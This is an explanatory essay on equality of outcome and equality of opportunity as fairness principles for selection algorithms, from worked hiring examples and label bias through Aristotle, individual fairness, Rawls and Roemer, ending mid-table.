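# Equality of outcome and equality of opportunity as principles for fair algorithms

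## What a selection algorithm does and what the two principles ask of it

Equality of outcome and equality of opportunity are two principles for the fair distribution of scarce goods such as jobs, loans and university places. Equality of outcome requires that people, or social groups on average, end up with equal shares of a good. For example, if women are half of the applicants for a set of jobs, they should get about half of the jobs. Equality of opportunity requires that only legitimate factors, such as skill or effort, affect a person's chance of success. It allows even very unequal results, as long as nobody lost out because of race, sex, parentage or any other illegitimate factor.

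Both principles are much older than computers, but many of the decisions they concern now involve a computer. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) lists health care, loans, criminal detention and tax audits among the benefits and sanctions that predictive algorithms help to distribute. Firms also use machine learning to filter résumés (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2023, *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Introduction). It is hard to argue about whether such a program is fair without knowing how it picks people.

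### From features to a decision

A selection algorithm starts from past cases. An employer's records, for example, hold some *features* of each person it once hired (exam grades, years of experience, aptitude test results) and a *label*, the fact that the algorithm has to predict. The label might be good job performance for an employer or repayment of a loan for a bank. A learning procedure finds patterns that connect the features with the label and turns them into a formula that gives each new applicant a *score*. The textbook's chapter *Classification* describes the best possible score as a lookup table that holds, for every combination of features, the share of people with that combination who have the label. In symbols, r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x), where X stands for the features and Y = 1 means that the person has the label.

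The employer needs a threshold to turn scores into decisions, and where to put it depends on how much damage each kind of mistake does. Suppose that hiring an unqualified person does three times as much damage as missing a qualified one. If someone's probability of being qualified is p, the expected damage is 3(1 − p) from hiring them and p from rejecting them. Hiring does less expected damage when p is above 3/4. If the two mistakes do equal damage, the threshold drops to 1/2.

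Often the number of places is fixed in advance. The employer then ranks everybody by score and works down the list until the places run out, so the number of places sets the threshold. Lecture notes from the University of Toronto make the same point about detention and call the intuition trivial: a court that must jail a fixed number of people and wants to prevent as much crime as possible jails those most likely to reoffend.

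All of this assumes that the decision does not change the outcome being predicted. *Classification* gives the example of a school that predicts which students will drop out and then helps them, so that fewer do. The assumption does little harm in a single round of hiring. Over many rounds it can fail badly, because people who never get a first job miss the experience that would have raised their score for the second.

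### Persons and groups

Equality can be assessed between individuals or between groups. When 2,000 people apply for 600 jobs, no rule can give every individual an equal outcome, because 600 will get a job and 1,400 will not. A lottery would equalise their chances but not their outcomes. So in debates about selection, equality of outcome is mostly a claim about groups, for instance that Black and white applicants should succeed at the same rate.

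Equality of opportunity applies more naturally to individuals. *Relative notions of fairness*, a later chapter of the same textbook, describes a narrow version in which people who are similar with respect to a task should get similar treatment, whatever groups they belong to. If race and sex have no bearing on the task, an employer who follows this rule will not discriminate by race or sex, but this is a by-product, since the rule does not mention groups.

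Most of the criteria that researchers have written down for algorithms refer to groups. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues name three common constraints: a ban on using protected attributes (traits, such as race or sex, whose use the law restricts), equal rates of favourable decisions across groups, and equal rates of error across groups. The inputs for a single applicant are enough to check the ban, but decision rates and error rates can only be calculated for groups. Group criteria are preferred for a practical reason, because nobody can observe an individual's chance of getting a job, while anyone with the records can count how many members of a group got one.

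Carey and Wu (2022) point out in *The Fairness Field Guide* that group statistics protect the "average" member of a group but give no guarantee to any particular person, or even to a subgroup. For example, an employer could hire equal shares of men and women and still reject nearly every woman over fifty.

### A hiring example

An employer has 600 jobs to fill, and two groups, A and B, each send 1,000 applicants. In A, 500 applicants are qualified, meaning that they would do the job well. In B, 250 are. Worse schools for B would be enough to produce this gap, though its cause does not matter yet. The employer has a single test, which scores each applicant "high" or "low". In both groups, 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones score high.

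| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified | 500 | 250 |
| Qualified and scoring high | 400 | 200 |
| Unqualified and scoring high | 100 | 150 |
| All high scorers | 500 | 350 |

Imagine for a moment that the employer had room for all 850 high scorers. Five figures would then describe the result:

- The *base rate* is the share of a group that is qualified: 50% in A and 25% in B.
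- The *selection rate* is the share of a group that gets a job: 50% in A and 35% in B.
- The *true positive rate* is the share of a group's qualified people who get a job: 80% in both groups.
- The *false positive rate* is the share of a group's unqualified people who get a job: 20% in both groups.
- *Precision* is the share of the people selected from a group who are qualified: 400 out of 500 in A, or 80%, and 200 out of 350 in B, or 57%.

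The test works equally well on both groups, but a high score is weaker evidence of being qualified in B, solely because B has a lower base rate of qualified applicants. Only 250 of B's applicants are qualified, while 750 are unqualified, and a fifth of those unqualified applicants still score high.

The false positive rate is the number of unqualified people selected divided by the total number of unqualified people. *Classification* and Carey and Wu both define it that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* instead divides the mistaken selections by everyone whom the algorithm predicted to have the trait. Carey and Wu call that fraction the false discovery rate, and it equals 100% minus precision. In group A the error makes no difference, because there are 500 unqualified people and 500 high scorers, so both rates are 20%. In group B the false positive rate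 is 150 out of 750, or 20%, while the false discovery rate is 150 out of 350, or 43%. Anyone who followed the encyclopedia's wording would wrongly conclude that the test has unequal false positive rates.

The word "positive" can also be misleading. Here it means getting a job, which people want. In predictions of crime or loan default, it usually means being marked as risky, so a false positive is someone who suffers for being marked as risky but would not have offended or defaulted.

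Suppose again that there are 600 places, and that the employer knows each applicant's group and wants as many qualified people as possible. The probability of being qualified is 80% for high scorers from A, 57% for high scorers from B, 20% for low scorers from A and about 8% for low scorers from B. The employer therefore takes all 500 high scorers from A, then fills the last 100 places at random from the 350 high scorers in B, because it cannot tell them apart.

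| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Hired | 500 | 100 |
| Qualified people hired | 400 | about 57 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 10% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 23% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 6% |
| Precision | 80% | 57% |

The employer hires about 457 qualified people. A lottery among all 2,000 applicants would have produced 225. If the employer knows only each applicant's test score and group, no other way of filling the places yields more qualified hires on average, because each time it replaces a high scorer from A with one from B, the expected number of qualified hires falls by about 0.23.

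Group A has twice as many qualified people as group B but gets five times as many jobs. A believer in equality of outcome will object to the unequal selection rates themselves. Demographic parity formalizes this objection by requiring that selection rates be equal.

Equality of opportunity is harder to apply. The employer can reply that it considered only how likely each applicant was to do the job well, and that no factor could be more legitimate. A qualified applicant from B can answer that she had a 23% chance of a job, while an equally qualified applicant from A had an 80% chance. The criterion of equal true positive rates forbids this gap. She could also point out that, of two people with the same high score, the one from A is certain of a job and the one from B has a 29% chance, although they differ only in their group. Both sides are arguing about relevant grounds and fair chances,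 but they disagree about whether group membership may count as evidence about a person when it is good evidence, and calculation cannot settle that disagreement.

### The label and the trait behind it

The example stipulates who is qualified. A real employer has only a record that serves as a proxy for qualification, and the record may be wrong in ways that differ between groups. In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) call this problem label bias, where the algorithm learns from an imperfect measurement of an outcome that matters but is not observed.

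In the best-known case, from American health care, Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) examined a commercial program that helped to choose patients for extra care. Their paper, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found that the program predicted each patient's future medical costs as a stand-in for illness. But Black patients had worse access to care, so less was spent on them than on equally ill white patients. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Cost is a poor indicator of how much care people need, but ordinary checks would not have caught the fault, according to *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026), because cost is a well-measured and reliable indicator of how much care people use.

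In criminal justice, the label is usually arrest and the trait is crime. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that the gap between the two can make extra information harmful. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, and suppose that where people live has little effect on whether they commit crimes. The person under heavy policing probably committed fewer offences, because it takes fewer offences there to build up the same record. That person is therefore less likely to offend again, but more likely to be arrested again. An algorithm that uses neighbourhood gets better at predicting arrests and worse at predicting crime. For scores that are linear in the extra feature, they prove that the feature should be left out when, with the other features held fixed, it correlates with the label in one direction and with the true outcome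 in the other.

Arrest data can overstate offending by Black people for some offences and understate it for others. Ample evidence shows that minorities run a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences, but Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, found the opposite for some violent crimes. They studied incidents known to the police in 16 US states from 2007 to 2016. Arrests followed 36% of robberies by white offenders and 19% of robberies by Black offenders. For murder the figures were closer, at 73% and 67%. Much of the difference came from geography. In Memphis, 89% of the offenders in simple assaults were Black, and 26% of those assaults led to an arrest. In and around Nashville, 57% of the offenders were Black, and 54% of the assaults led to an arrest. Within each area, Black and white offenders faced similar arrest rates.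 An analyst who wants to correct for the error in arrest data therefore needs to know both the offence and the place, because its direction depends on them.

Employers face the same difficulty, and they also choose the label themselves. *Relative notions of fairness* imagines a firm that looks for applicants who will accept low pay. Such a firm could treat similar people similarly, by its own standard, without rewarding anything that most people would call merit. Even a sensible-looking label can mislead. Benson, Li and Shue (2021), in *“Potential” and the Gender Promotion Gap*, studied about 30,000 management-track employees of a large retail chain, whose managers rated them on performance and on "potential". Women got higher ratings for performance and substantially lower ones for potential, and the difference in potential ratings accounted for 30 to 50% of the gender gap in promotions.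 Yet women later outperformed men who had the same potential rating. An algorithm trained to predict those ratings could be very accurate and would still mark women down. If managers had underrated people from group B in the same way, B would have more than 250 qualified applicants, and every rate in the example that depends on that number would be wrong.

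## Aristotle's principle that like cases be treated alike

The employer in the hiring example and a rejected applicant from group B can both appeal to Aristotle's principle that like cases should be treated alike and unlike cases differently, but they disagree about which applicants are alike.

### Shares in proportion to merit

The classic statement comes from the fourth century BC. In book V, chapter 3 of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, a just distribution is a proportion with at least four terms, two people and two shares:

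A's share / B's share = A's merit / B's merit

If two partners contributed to a venture in the ratio of three to one, and it made 80 coins, the just division is 60 and 20. Aristotle adds that someone who acts unjustly takes too much of a good and leaves the victim with too little. The formula equates ratios, so it requires equal shares only where merit is equal.

Book III of Aristotle's *Politics* applies the idea to political power. Chapter 12 opens with the common opinion that justice is a kind of equality and that equals ought to receive equal things. But as chapter 9 explains, people who agree on this still disagree about how to measure merit. Oligarchs think that the rich deserve more power because of their wealth, while democrats think that all free citizens deserve the same power because they are equally free. Each side treats one respect in which people are equal or unequal as the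 only one that counts. Aristotle himself starts from the purpose of a city, which he thinks is to let its citizens live well, and concludes that those who contribute most to that purpose deserve the larger share, even if others are richer or better born.

In chapter 12, Aristotle makes the same point with flutes. Suppose one man plays the flute better than anyone else but is ugly and comes from a poor family. Aristotle would still give him the best flutes because beauty and birth, even if they are worth more than musical skill, have no bearing on playing the flute.

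The flute example is persuasive because nobody disputes what flutes are for. University places are harder to allocate because a university might exist to reward achievement at school or to supply a region with doctors, and these purposes favour different applicants. The example also takes the players' present skill as given, which leaves out the person who would have been the best player if anyone had paid for lessons.

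Philosophers call such a principle *formal* because it requires a just distribution to treat like cases alike but does not specify which likenesses count. Waldron (1991), in *The Substance of Equality*, gives the example of a police force with a minimum height. The force turns away short men and short women alike, so it treats like cases alike if height is the relevant likeness. Critics will object that height is a poor measure of who would make a good officer, and that the rule excludes far more women than men. They may well be right, but their objection does not follow from the principle itself.

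### Westen's argument that the principle is empty

The American law professor Peter Westen concluded that the principle does no work at all. Westen (1982), in *The Empty Idea of Equality*, argued roughly as follows:

1. No two people are alike in every respect. If "likes" meant people who are alike in every respect, the principle would apply to nobody.
2. Any two people are alike in some respect. If "likes" meant people who are alike in some respect, everybody would have to get the same treatment.
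3. So "likes" must mean people who are alike in a morally relevant respect.
4. Nature does not reveal which respects are morally relevant. To call two people morally alike, one must already have a rule that prescribes a certain treatment for people of a certain kind.
5. The principle therefore comes down to this: people whom a rule requires us to treat alike should, by that rule, get the same treatment.

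The fifth step is a tautology. Anyone who has the rule can apply it to each person without mentioning equality. Westen thought that talk of equality also misleads people into believing that equality supports their conclusions, when an unstated rule does. He wanted lawyers and moralists to stop appealing to equality.

Burton (1982), in *Comment on "Empty Ideas"*, replies that if equality is empty because it needs help from outside, then so are rules. Burton asks whether the American constitutional rule that protects freedom of speech covers hanging the state governor in effigy. The words of the rule do not settle this, so a judge has to compare cases and decide whether the act is more like a speech against the governor or more like a real hanging. This is a good defence of comparison as a way of thinking, but Westen's main point still holds, since the judge needs some view about which similarities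 matter.

Kent Greenawalt, another American law professor, looked for a case in which the principle gives a reason that no other rule supplies. He imagined identical twins with identical backgrounds who are equally to blame for a burglary. The first twin has received probation, but the judge sentencing the second believes prison would have been right for both. Greenawalt thought this judge has some reason to choose probation anyway, simply because the first twin got it. A rule such as "give offenders what they deserve" cannot supply that reason, because the judge believes that rule requires prison.

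Peters (2000), in *Outcomes, Reasons, and Equality*, uses an example to test the intuition that equal treatment matters in itself. A parent gives Emily cake, decides that this was a mistake, and then hears the same request from her brother Andy, who has an equal claim. Giving Andy cake would keep the peace, but that reason concerns consequences, so Peters supposes that neither child will ever find out what the other got. Anyone still inclined to give Andy cake values equal treatment for its own sake. Peters suspects that many people would be, and thinks they are mistaken. Greenawalt replied that people feel wronged when they are treated worse than an equal, and that a good decision-maker gives this some weight, but Peters counts that feeling as another consequence.

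If Greenawalt is right, the principle has some content, but it gives little help with the hard question in selection, which is what inputs should count. It does give a lender a reason to hesitate before adopting a new model that would reject people the old one would have accepted. Between updates, an ordinary scoring program is already consistent, because identical inputs produce identical scores.

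### Similar people, similar chances

Computer scientists have turned the maxim into a mathematical condition, usually called *individual fairness*. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, start from a distance d(x, y) between any two people x and y, which measures how different they are for the task at hand. Zero means that they are alike. If p(x) is the chance that x gets the job, the condition is

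|p(x) − p(y)| ≤ d(x, y).

If the distance between two applicants is 0.1 and one has a 60% chance of a given result, the other's chance must be between 50% and 70%. When there are more than two possible results, such as several credit card offers, the statistical distance between the two applicants' probabilities replaces the difference in their chances. This is half the sum of the absolute differences over all the results. Within these limits the firm may pursue its own goals, and linear programming, a standard method, finds its best permitted policy.

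The condition concerns people's chances of getting a job because nobody can divide the job itself in proportion to merit. Under a strict threshold, somebody with a 76% probability of being qualified can get the job while somebody with a 74% probability gets nothing. A weighted lottery can give them slightly different chances instead, which is closer to Aristotle's idea of proportion.

This approach depends on the choice of distance, which Dwork and colleagues do not trust the firm to make. They expect a regulator to impose the distance or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and they want it to be public and open to revision. Ideally it would capture the truth about who is similar to whom, but in practice it would be society's best approximation. They admit that justifying it is among the hardest parts of their scheme. Carey and Wu stress that what counts as similar can depend on the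 setting. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) mentions an alternative by the computer scientist Christina Ilvento, which uses a human arbiter to help judge similarity.

Whether individual fairness leads to demographic parity, meaning equal selection rates, also depends on how the distance between people is defined. The *Earthmover distance* between two groups treats each group as a heap of earth spread over a map on which similar people lie close together. It is the least work needed to reshape one heap into the other, where work is the share of earth moved times how far it travels. Dwork and colleagues prove that, if no two people are more than 1 apart, the largest gap in selection rates that individual fairness allows equals the Earthmover distance between the groups. Individual fairness therefore guarantees parity only if the two groups are spread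 over the map in the same way.

The hiring example shows how much the condition leaves open. On the crudest measure, two applicants are either alike (distance 0, so their chances must be the same) or unlike (distance 1, so the condition doesn't limit how much their chances differ). The table gives three definitions of "alike". In each row, the employer fills its 600 jobs with as many qualified people as the condition permits.

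| Applicants are alike if they have the same... | Largest gap in selection rates allowed | Jobs for A | Jobs for B | Qualified people hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| probability of being qualified, given score and group | 100 points | 500 | 100 | 457 |
| test score | 15 points | 353 | 247 | 424 |
| rank within their own group | 0 points | 300 | 300 | 411 |

The top row permits the employer's original policy. In the middle row, all 850 high scorers must have the same chance, which is 600 in 850, or 71%. The 15 points come from the difference between the share of A who score high, 50%, and the share of B who do, 35%. In the bottom row, the 200th-best applicant from B must have the same chance as the 200th-best from A, with ties broken by lot, and demographic parity follows.

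Dwork and colleagues discuss adjusting the measure of distance between people by ranking each person within their own group. They connect this with one philosophy behind affirmative action, which holds that when groups have had unequal access to resources, present scores do not fully reflect potential, so the strongest members of the disadvantaged group resemble the strongest members of the other. They note that some American colleges already add points to the test scores of disadvantaged students. For cases where the distance is not adjusted, they also offer a procedure that enforces parity between groups, keeps the requirement to treat similar people similarly within each group, and relaxes it between groups as little as possible.

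### Consistent treatment can still be unfair

Dwork and colleagues describe a case in which their condition fails to protect a minority. A lender's customers fall into two clusters by credit score. The minority is a tenth of the population, and 90% of its members are in the low cluster, along with 10% of the majority. The condition allows the lender to show the two clusters different advertisements because their credit scores are far apart. A lender hostile to the minority can therefore show the low cluster an advertisement so offensive that everyone who reads it leaves. The lender still meets the condition, because it has treated similar people similarly, but it loses nine-tenths of its minority customers and only a tenth of the others.

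In *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (2021), the philosopher Will Fleisher argues generally against individual fairness as a definition of fairness. He starts from counterexamples of this sort and argues that consistency is not enough, because a decision-maker can treat everybody consistently and badly. He also warns that if engineers learn the distance from human judgments of similarity, they may build in the judges' unconscious bias. His third objection resembles Westen's. Somebody has to make moral judgments about what is relevant before there is any distance to use, so the condition cannot be the source of those judgments. Finally, some tasks involve values that have no common scale. A scholarship committee may care about both talent and hardship, and there may be no fact about how much hardship equals how much talent. If so, no single number measures how similar two candidates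 are.

The objection about prior moral judgments seems to matter most for the choice between outcome and opportunity. Individual fairness is still useful despite this objection, because once people have agreed on a distance, they can use the condition to catch a firm that departs from it. Fleisher therefore keeps individual fairness as one tool among several.

Reuben Binns argues in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2020) that the principles behind individual and group fairness do not conflict, although many technical papers treat the two as rival goals and look for a compromise. If someone thinks that one group's lower scores come from unfair disadvantage, that is a reason both to correct for it when comparing individuals and to want more equal selection rates. Someone who thinks that the scores reflect fair differences has no reason to do either. On this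 view, the conflict appears when people apply the measures without asking where the unfairness came from.

The table partly supports Binns's view that the conflict is only apparent. If likeness is measured by rank, individual fairness and demographic parity are compatible. If it is measured by test score, giving each group 300 jobs means that high scorers from B have an 86% chance of a job and high scorers from A have a 60% chance, which violates the individual fairness condition. A rejected high scorer from A could complain about this, but the complaint assumes that the test score is the right measure of likeness, which is what the two sides disagree about.

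Binns also distinguishes individual fairness from what lawyers call individual justice, which means judging each case on its own facts rather than by a generalisation. An algorithm that gives the same score to everyone with the same recorded features is consistent, but it still generalises about them.

### Unlike cases

Dwork and colleagues' condition covers only half of the maxim, because it limits how differently a firm may treat two people but never requires the firm to treat them differently. If the employer gave all 2,000 applicants the same 30% chance, it would satisfy the condition however the distance between applicants was measured. That lottery would violate Aristotle's principle of proportion, which requires unequal shares where merit is unequal.

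Research on language models has neglected this half as well. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 sets of questions that test for bias and found that a model could score perfectly on 32 of them by ignoring group differences. Yet some differences matter. The American military draft, for example, has applied only to men, and an employer may have to exempt a hijab, but not a baseball cap, from a ban on headgear.

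Wang and colleagues therefore wrote eight benchmarks of 2,000 questions each. Four are descriptive, with answers that depend on facts such as the law, and four are normative, with answers that depend on values, as in a question about who should avoid wearing a Native American war bonnet to a costume party. In each benchmark, half of the questions call for distinguishing between two groups and half for treating them the same. *Difference awareness* is the share of the first half on which the model picks the correct group. *Contextual awareness* is the number of those correct picks divided by the sum of that number and the number of questions in the second half on which the model wrongly singles out a group. A model that gets 600 of the first 1,000 right and wrongly singles out a group in 200 of the others scores 0.6 for difference awareness and 600/800, or 0.75, for contextual awareness.

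The results for ten models showed that difference awareness is a separate dimension of fairness. Existing bias tests do not measure it, and more capable models do not necessarily have it. Standard remedies could make matters worse, since a model told to avoid bias, for example, might start to deny real differences.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, think that models can often recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is easier. They gave the four normative benchmarks to ten models, including the more recent GPT-5.6-Luna, and had each model decide whether the situation justified treating the groups differently before it answered. This method produced the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark. That count is weaker evidence than it looks, since a model can also raise its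 difference awareness by treating groups differently in every case. Zhang and colleagues also found that correcting a model's initial decision did not always improve its final answer, and sometimes made it worse, so correctly judging whether two cases are alike does not ensure that a model treats them appropriately.

The normative benchmarks also need an answer key, and writing one requires choosing between contested values. One question is whether there should be a conscious effort to raise the representation of Black Americans, white Americans, or neither among teachers in higher education. The benchmark counts "Black Americans" as correct because they are under-represented. Someone who believes in equality of outcome would agree, but someone who believes in equality of opportunity would first want to know whether Black candidates had a fair chance, and might choose "neither" if they did.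 Wang and colleagues accept that people with other values may reject some of their normative benchmarks, and advise users to choose the ones that suit their purpose.

### Why the maxim cannot choose between outcome and opportunity

Both principles fit Aristotle's formula. Under equality of opportunity, two applicants are alike when they match on the legitimate factors, usually taken to be merit. Under equality of outcome, applied to groups, the groups are alike in what they can claim, so unequal average shares are unequal treatment of equals. Both sides of the dispute over COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending for American courts, can also invoke the formula. One side compares defendants with the same score, and the other compares defendants who did not reoffend.

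Consistency cannot decide between equal outcomes and equal opportunity, because each can be applied consistently. The employer can give group B 100, 247 or 300 jobs and treat like cases alike every time. A reason to prefer one measure of likeness has to come from somewhere else, such as the purpose of the job or how people gained their qualifications. Waldron thinks that equality also matters in choosing the measure, since arguments about which one to use often rest on the idea that all people have equal worth and a right to equal concern and respect. That idea rules out any measure that counts some people's interests for less because of their race. But defenders of equal outcomes and defenders of equal opportunity can both accept it, and they disagree about what it requires.

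## Equality of opportunity in political philosophy

People who believe in equality of opportunity agree that some obstacles to success are unfair, but they disagree about which ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity* places versions of the ideal on a spectrum, based on how many obstacles are unfair under each. At one end, equality of opportunity requires only that no law keeps anybody out. Near the other end, every disadvantage a person did not choose counts as unfair.

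### Open competitions

The least demanding version of equality of opportunity requires only that no law, formal rule or threat stop anyone from competing for a position. A law barring women from the army violates it, but an army could satisfy it while rejecting every woman who applies. A slightly stricter version also requires employers to advertise their vacancies and forbids technical barriers designed to keep particular people out, such as the literacy tests once used against Black voters in the United States.

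The next version adds a ban on discrimination. Race, sex, religion and family connections may not raise or lower anyone's chances, so the army can no longer reject applicants for being women. It can still choose recruits by lot, or take whoever arrives first, because neither method discriminates.

Meritocratic equality of opportunity, also known as "careers open to talents", rules out the lottery too, because it requires an open competition that the best-qualified candidate wins. One reason to value this is that it gets the best person into each job, but an employer with that aim can skip the competition and headhunt. Another is that it gives every candidate a fair hearing, in which case the employer should hold the competition even if it sometimes produces a weaker appointment.

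These reasons lead to different judgments of the hiring example, where the employer used group membership as evidence of ability. Someone who only wants capable people in jobs has little reason to object, but someone who cares about a fair hearing will object that qualified applicants from B lost places because of their group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that even the first person might condemn such profiling, either because it violates a separate moral principle or because it still misjudges individuals.

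Selection by merit can also conflict with the ban on discrimination. Suppose a restaurant owner wants a waiter who is punctual, honest and, above all, likely to bring customers back. The owner has no racial prejudice, but most of the customers do, and they will stay away if a member of a despised minority serves them. By the owner's criteria, no minority candidate can be the best qualified. The thinnest version of the ideal permits the owner to hire only white waiters, because no law or threat stops anyone from applying. An unqualified rule of merit seems to require this, but the ban on discrimination forbids it.

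Philosophers call the ability to produce a response in customers a *reaction qualification*. Some of these have to count, since a comedy club must hire people its audience finds funny. Employers could exclude reactions that express contempt for a group, but then merit would no longer mean whatever serves the employer's purposes, and somebody would have to decide which purposes are legitimate. The same problem affects the choice of a label, the outcome a program is trained to predict. A program trained to predict waiters' tips would learn the customers' prejudice even if nobody at the restaurant shared it.

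### The warrior society

Another problem with selection by merit is that people may have had unequal chances to acquire merit. Bernard Williams's *The Idea of Equality* (1962) gives the classic illustration, an imaginary society in which warriors enjoy great prestige and need great physical strength. At first, they come only from certain wealthy families. Reformers then change the rules so that anyone may compete and the strongest are chosen. Yet nearly all the new warriors still come from wealthy families, because the poor are too badly fed to grow strong.

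The wealthy insist that equality of opportunity now exists. They say that they exclude people for being weak, not for being poor, and that it is just bad luck that the poor are also weak. Their claim is correct under all three versions of the ideal described so far, because no law keeps the poor out, the judges do not discriminate, and the best-qualified candidates win.

Williams finds the reply cynical. On his definition, equality of opportunity requires that the grounds for allocating a good be appropriate to it, and that people from all sections of society have an equal chance of satisfying them. He rejects two simpler definitions. The first, that the rules must not exclude any section of society in advance, fails because every rule excludes somebody. An ability test excludes the less able, just as a fee excludes the poor. The second requires only that the grounds be appropriate to the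 good. It would allow people who gave school places to the rich, and sincerely thought wealth an appropriate ground, to describe their system as equality of opportunity, which is absurd.

This condition depends on what people could change. The poor are weak because poverty leaves them hungry, and the society could feed them. Williams treats a person's curable environment as part of what society does to that person, not part of who the person is. A system therefore falls short of equality of opportunity if one section of society does worse because of a disadvantage that reform could remove. Williams applied this to the British "eleven-plus", an exam that decided which children went to academically selective schools and that favoured children more the higher their social class. On this argument, unequal results between groups can count as a sign of unequal opportunity. The political theorist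 Anne Phillips later defended this use of outcomes.

It is hard to say where the demand for reform should stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy extends the story by supposing that the state feeds everybody, but only the schools of the rich teach sword-fighting. If the state then adds sword-fighting to every school, rich parents can pay for private tutors. Williams goes further and imagines that surgeons could improve children's brains, but only the rich could afford the operation. Even genetic differences would then begin to look like a removable disadvantage. Once everything about a person is open to change, Williams observes, equality of opportunity and absolute equality seem to coincide.

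### Rawls and fair chances

The American philosopher John Rawls tried to rule out advantages that come from social class. His principle of *fair equality of opportunity* requires that positions be open to all on merit, and that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it have the same prospects of success, whatever class they come from. Both the warrior society and the private sword lessons violate this principle. It still allows people to do better because they have more natural talent or try harder.

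As worded, Rawls's principle rules out only the effects of social class on people's prospects. Suppose that ambitious parents are spread evenly across rich and poor families, and that their children get ahead. Class then has no effect on anyone's prospects, so the principle permits the result, although the other children's chances seem no fairer than before. The principle also leaves out disadvantages that girls or members of racial minorities face at home or at school, so several philosophers have wanted to broaden it.

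A deeper difficulty is that class shapes both talent and effort. Children from richer homes usually get a better education and may grow up more confident that effort will be rewarded. If "talent" means developed ability, the principle still lets these advantages affect who is selected. If it means native ability, selectors have to look for something they can hardly measure and that is often not what the job needs. A tall, athletic, well-coordinated person who has never played basketball may have great native talent for it, but a team should not prefer that person to a skilled player. Even native talent may depend on class, since poor nutrition in pregnancy can affect a child before birth.

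Part of the difficulty goes away if the two halves of the principle apply to different things. Equality of opportunity can limit what an employer or a university may take into account in a single selection. It can also be a feature of a whole society, present only if people's backgrounds do not hold them back. A basketball team meets the constraint on selection by picking the best players, while society meets the broader requirement by making sure that talented children from every class learn to play.

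Fair selection and equal prospects can each exist without the other. If every racial group in a country discriminated against the others when hiring, the effects could balance out so that everyone had the same overall prospects, even though every selection was unfair. In the more realistic reverse case, employers choose strictly on merit, but some candidates went to much worse schools. If bad schools explain group B's lower base rate in the hiring example, the employer could select fairly and B's members would still lack a fair chance.

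Philosophers disagree about what the employer should do about that. According to one view reported by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, selection by merit is appropriate only if all candidates have had an equal chance to acquire merit. Sometimes a better test can solve the problem. If expensive schools raise pupils' grades without making them better at mathematics, a university can set its own examination and judge merit more accurately. But if those schools do make their pupils better at mathematics, no test will remove the advantage, and the university has to either accept an unfair result or depart from selection by merit.

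### Unchosen disadvantage

Even if Rawls's principle could neutralise class completely, the naturally strong would still become warriors and the naturally weak would not. *Luck egalitarians* object to both kinds of advantage, because people don't earn their natural strength any more than they earn rich parents. In *Luck egalitarianism and prioritarianism* (2000), Richard Arneson describes the ideal society as one with no inequalities in life prospects except those that arise from voluntary choice or faulty conduct for which people can reasonably be held responsible. In *Why Not Socialism?*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen called the removal of status barriers alone "bourgeois" equality of opportunity, and the version that also corrects for natural talent "socialist".

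Luck egalitarianism relies on a distinction that the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew between option luck and brute luck. *Option luck* is the result of a gamble that a person could have foreseen and declined, such as buying a share that then rises. *Brute luck* is all other luck, such as being hit by a meteorite. Luck egalitarians accept inequalities that come from option luck and reject those that come from brute luck. Their aim is not equal chances as such, so they would object to a compulsory lottery that made some people rich and others poor, even if everybody had the same chance of winning, because the losers would have done nothing to deserve their poverty.

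Luck egalitarianism usually concerns how people's whole lives go, so it gives little guidance on any single selection. It does not require an army to recruit weak warriors, as long as the weak have equally good prospects overall. The waiter who loses a job because of customers' prejudice has suffered bad brute luck and has a claim to be no worse off, but that claim might be met with money or a different job. Most people would think the restaurant also wronged the waiter, which is a reason to keep the ban on discrimination alongside luck egalitarianism.

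Separating choice from luck is also hard in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares Sydney, whose rich parents can pay university fees, with Miriam, whose parents struggle with household bills. Sydney goes to university and Miriam takes a low-paid job. Both made a choice, but Miriam chose from worse options. If she had needed a wage immediately to buy medicine for her mother, it would be strange to blame her later poverty on her choice.

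### Roemer's types

The economist John Roemer proposed a way to make the distinction without examining each person's choices. Roemer (2002), in *Equality of opportunity*, sets it out roughly as follows:

1. Pick the outcome that matters, such as wages or life expectancy.
2. List the *circumstances* for which society does not hold people responsible, such as their parents' education.
3. Put everyone with the same circumstances into one *type*.
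4. Rank the members of each type by effort.
5. Choose the policy that brings the outcomes of people at the same rank in different types as close together as possible, at the highest level possible.

In the fourth step, the unusual one, Roemer measures how hard people tried by their rank within their own type. He does not compare effort directly across types because the typical amount of effort in a type is itself a result of circumstances. Suppose that effort runs evenly from 1 to 2 among advantaged people and from 0.25 to 1.25 among disadvantaged people. An effort of 1.25 is at the top of the disadvantaged type but only a quarter of the way up the advantaged one. Roemer concludes that a disadvantaged person with this effort tried very hard and an advantaged person with the same effort did not.

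Suppose that the two types are equally large and that a person's yearly wage is $20,000 times effort, plus $2 for every dollar the state spent on that person's schooling. The state can spend an average of $10,000 per child. The table compares equal spending with spending $13,750 on each disadvantaged child and $6,250 on each advantaged one.

| Rank within type | Advantaged, equal spending | Disadvantaged, equal spending | Either type, unequal spending |
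|---|---|---|---|
| 20th centile | $44,000 | $29,000 | $36,500 |
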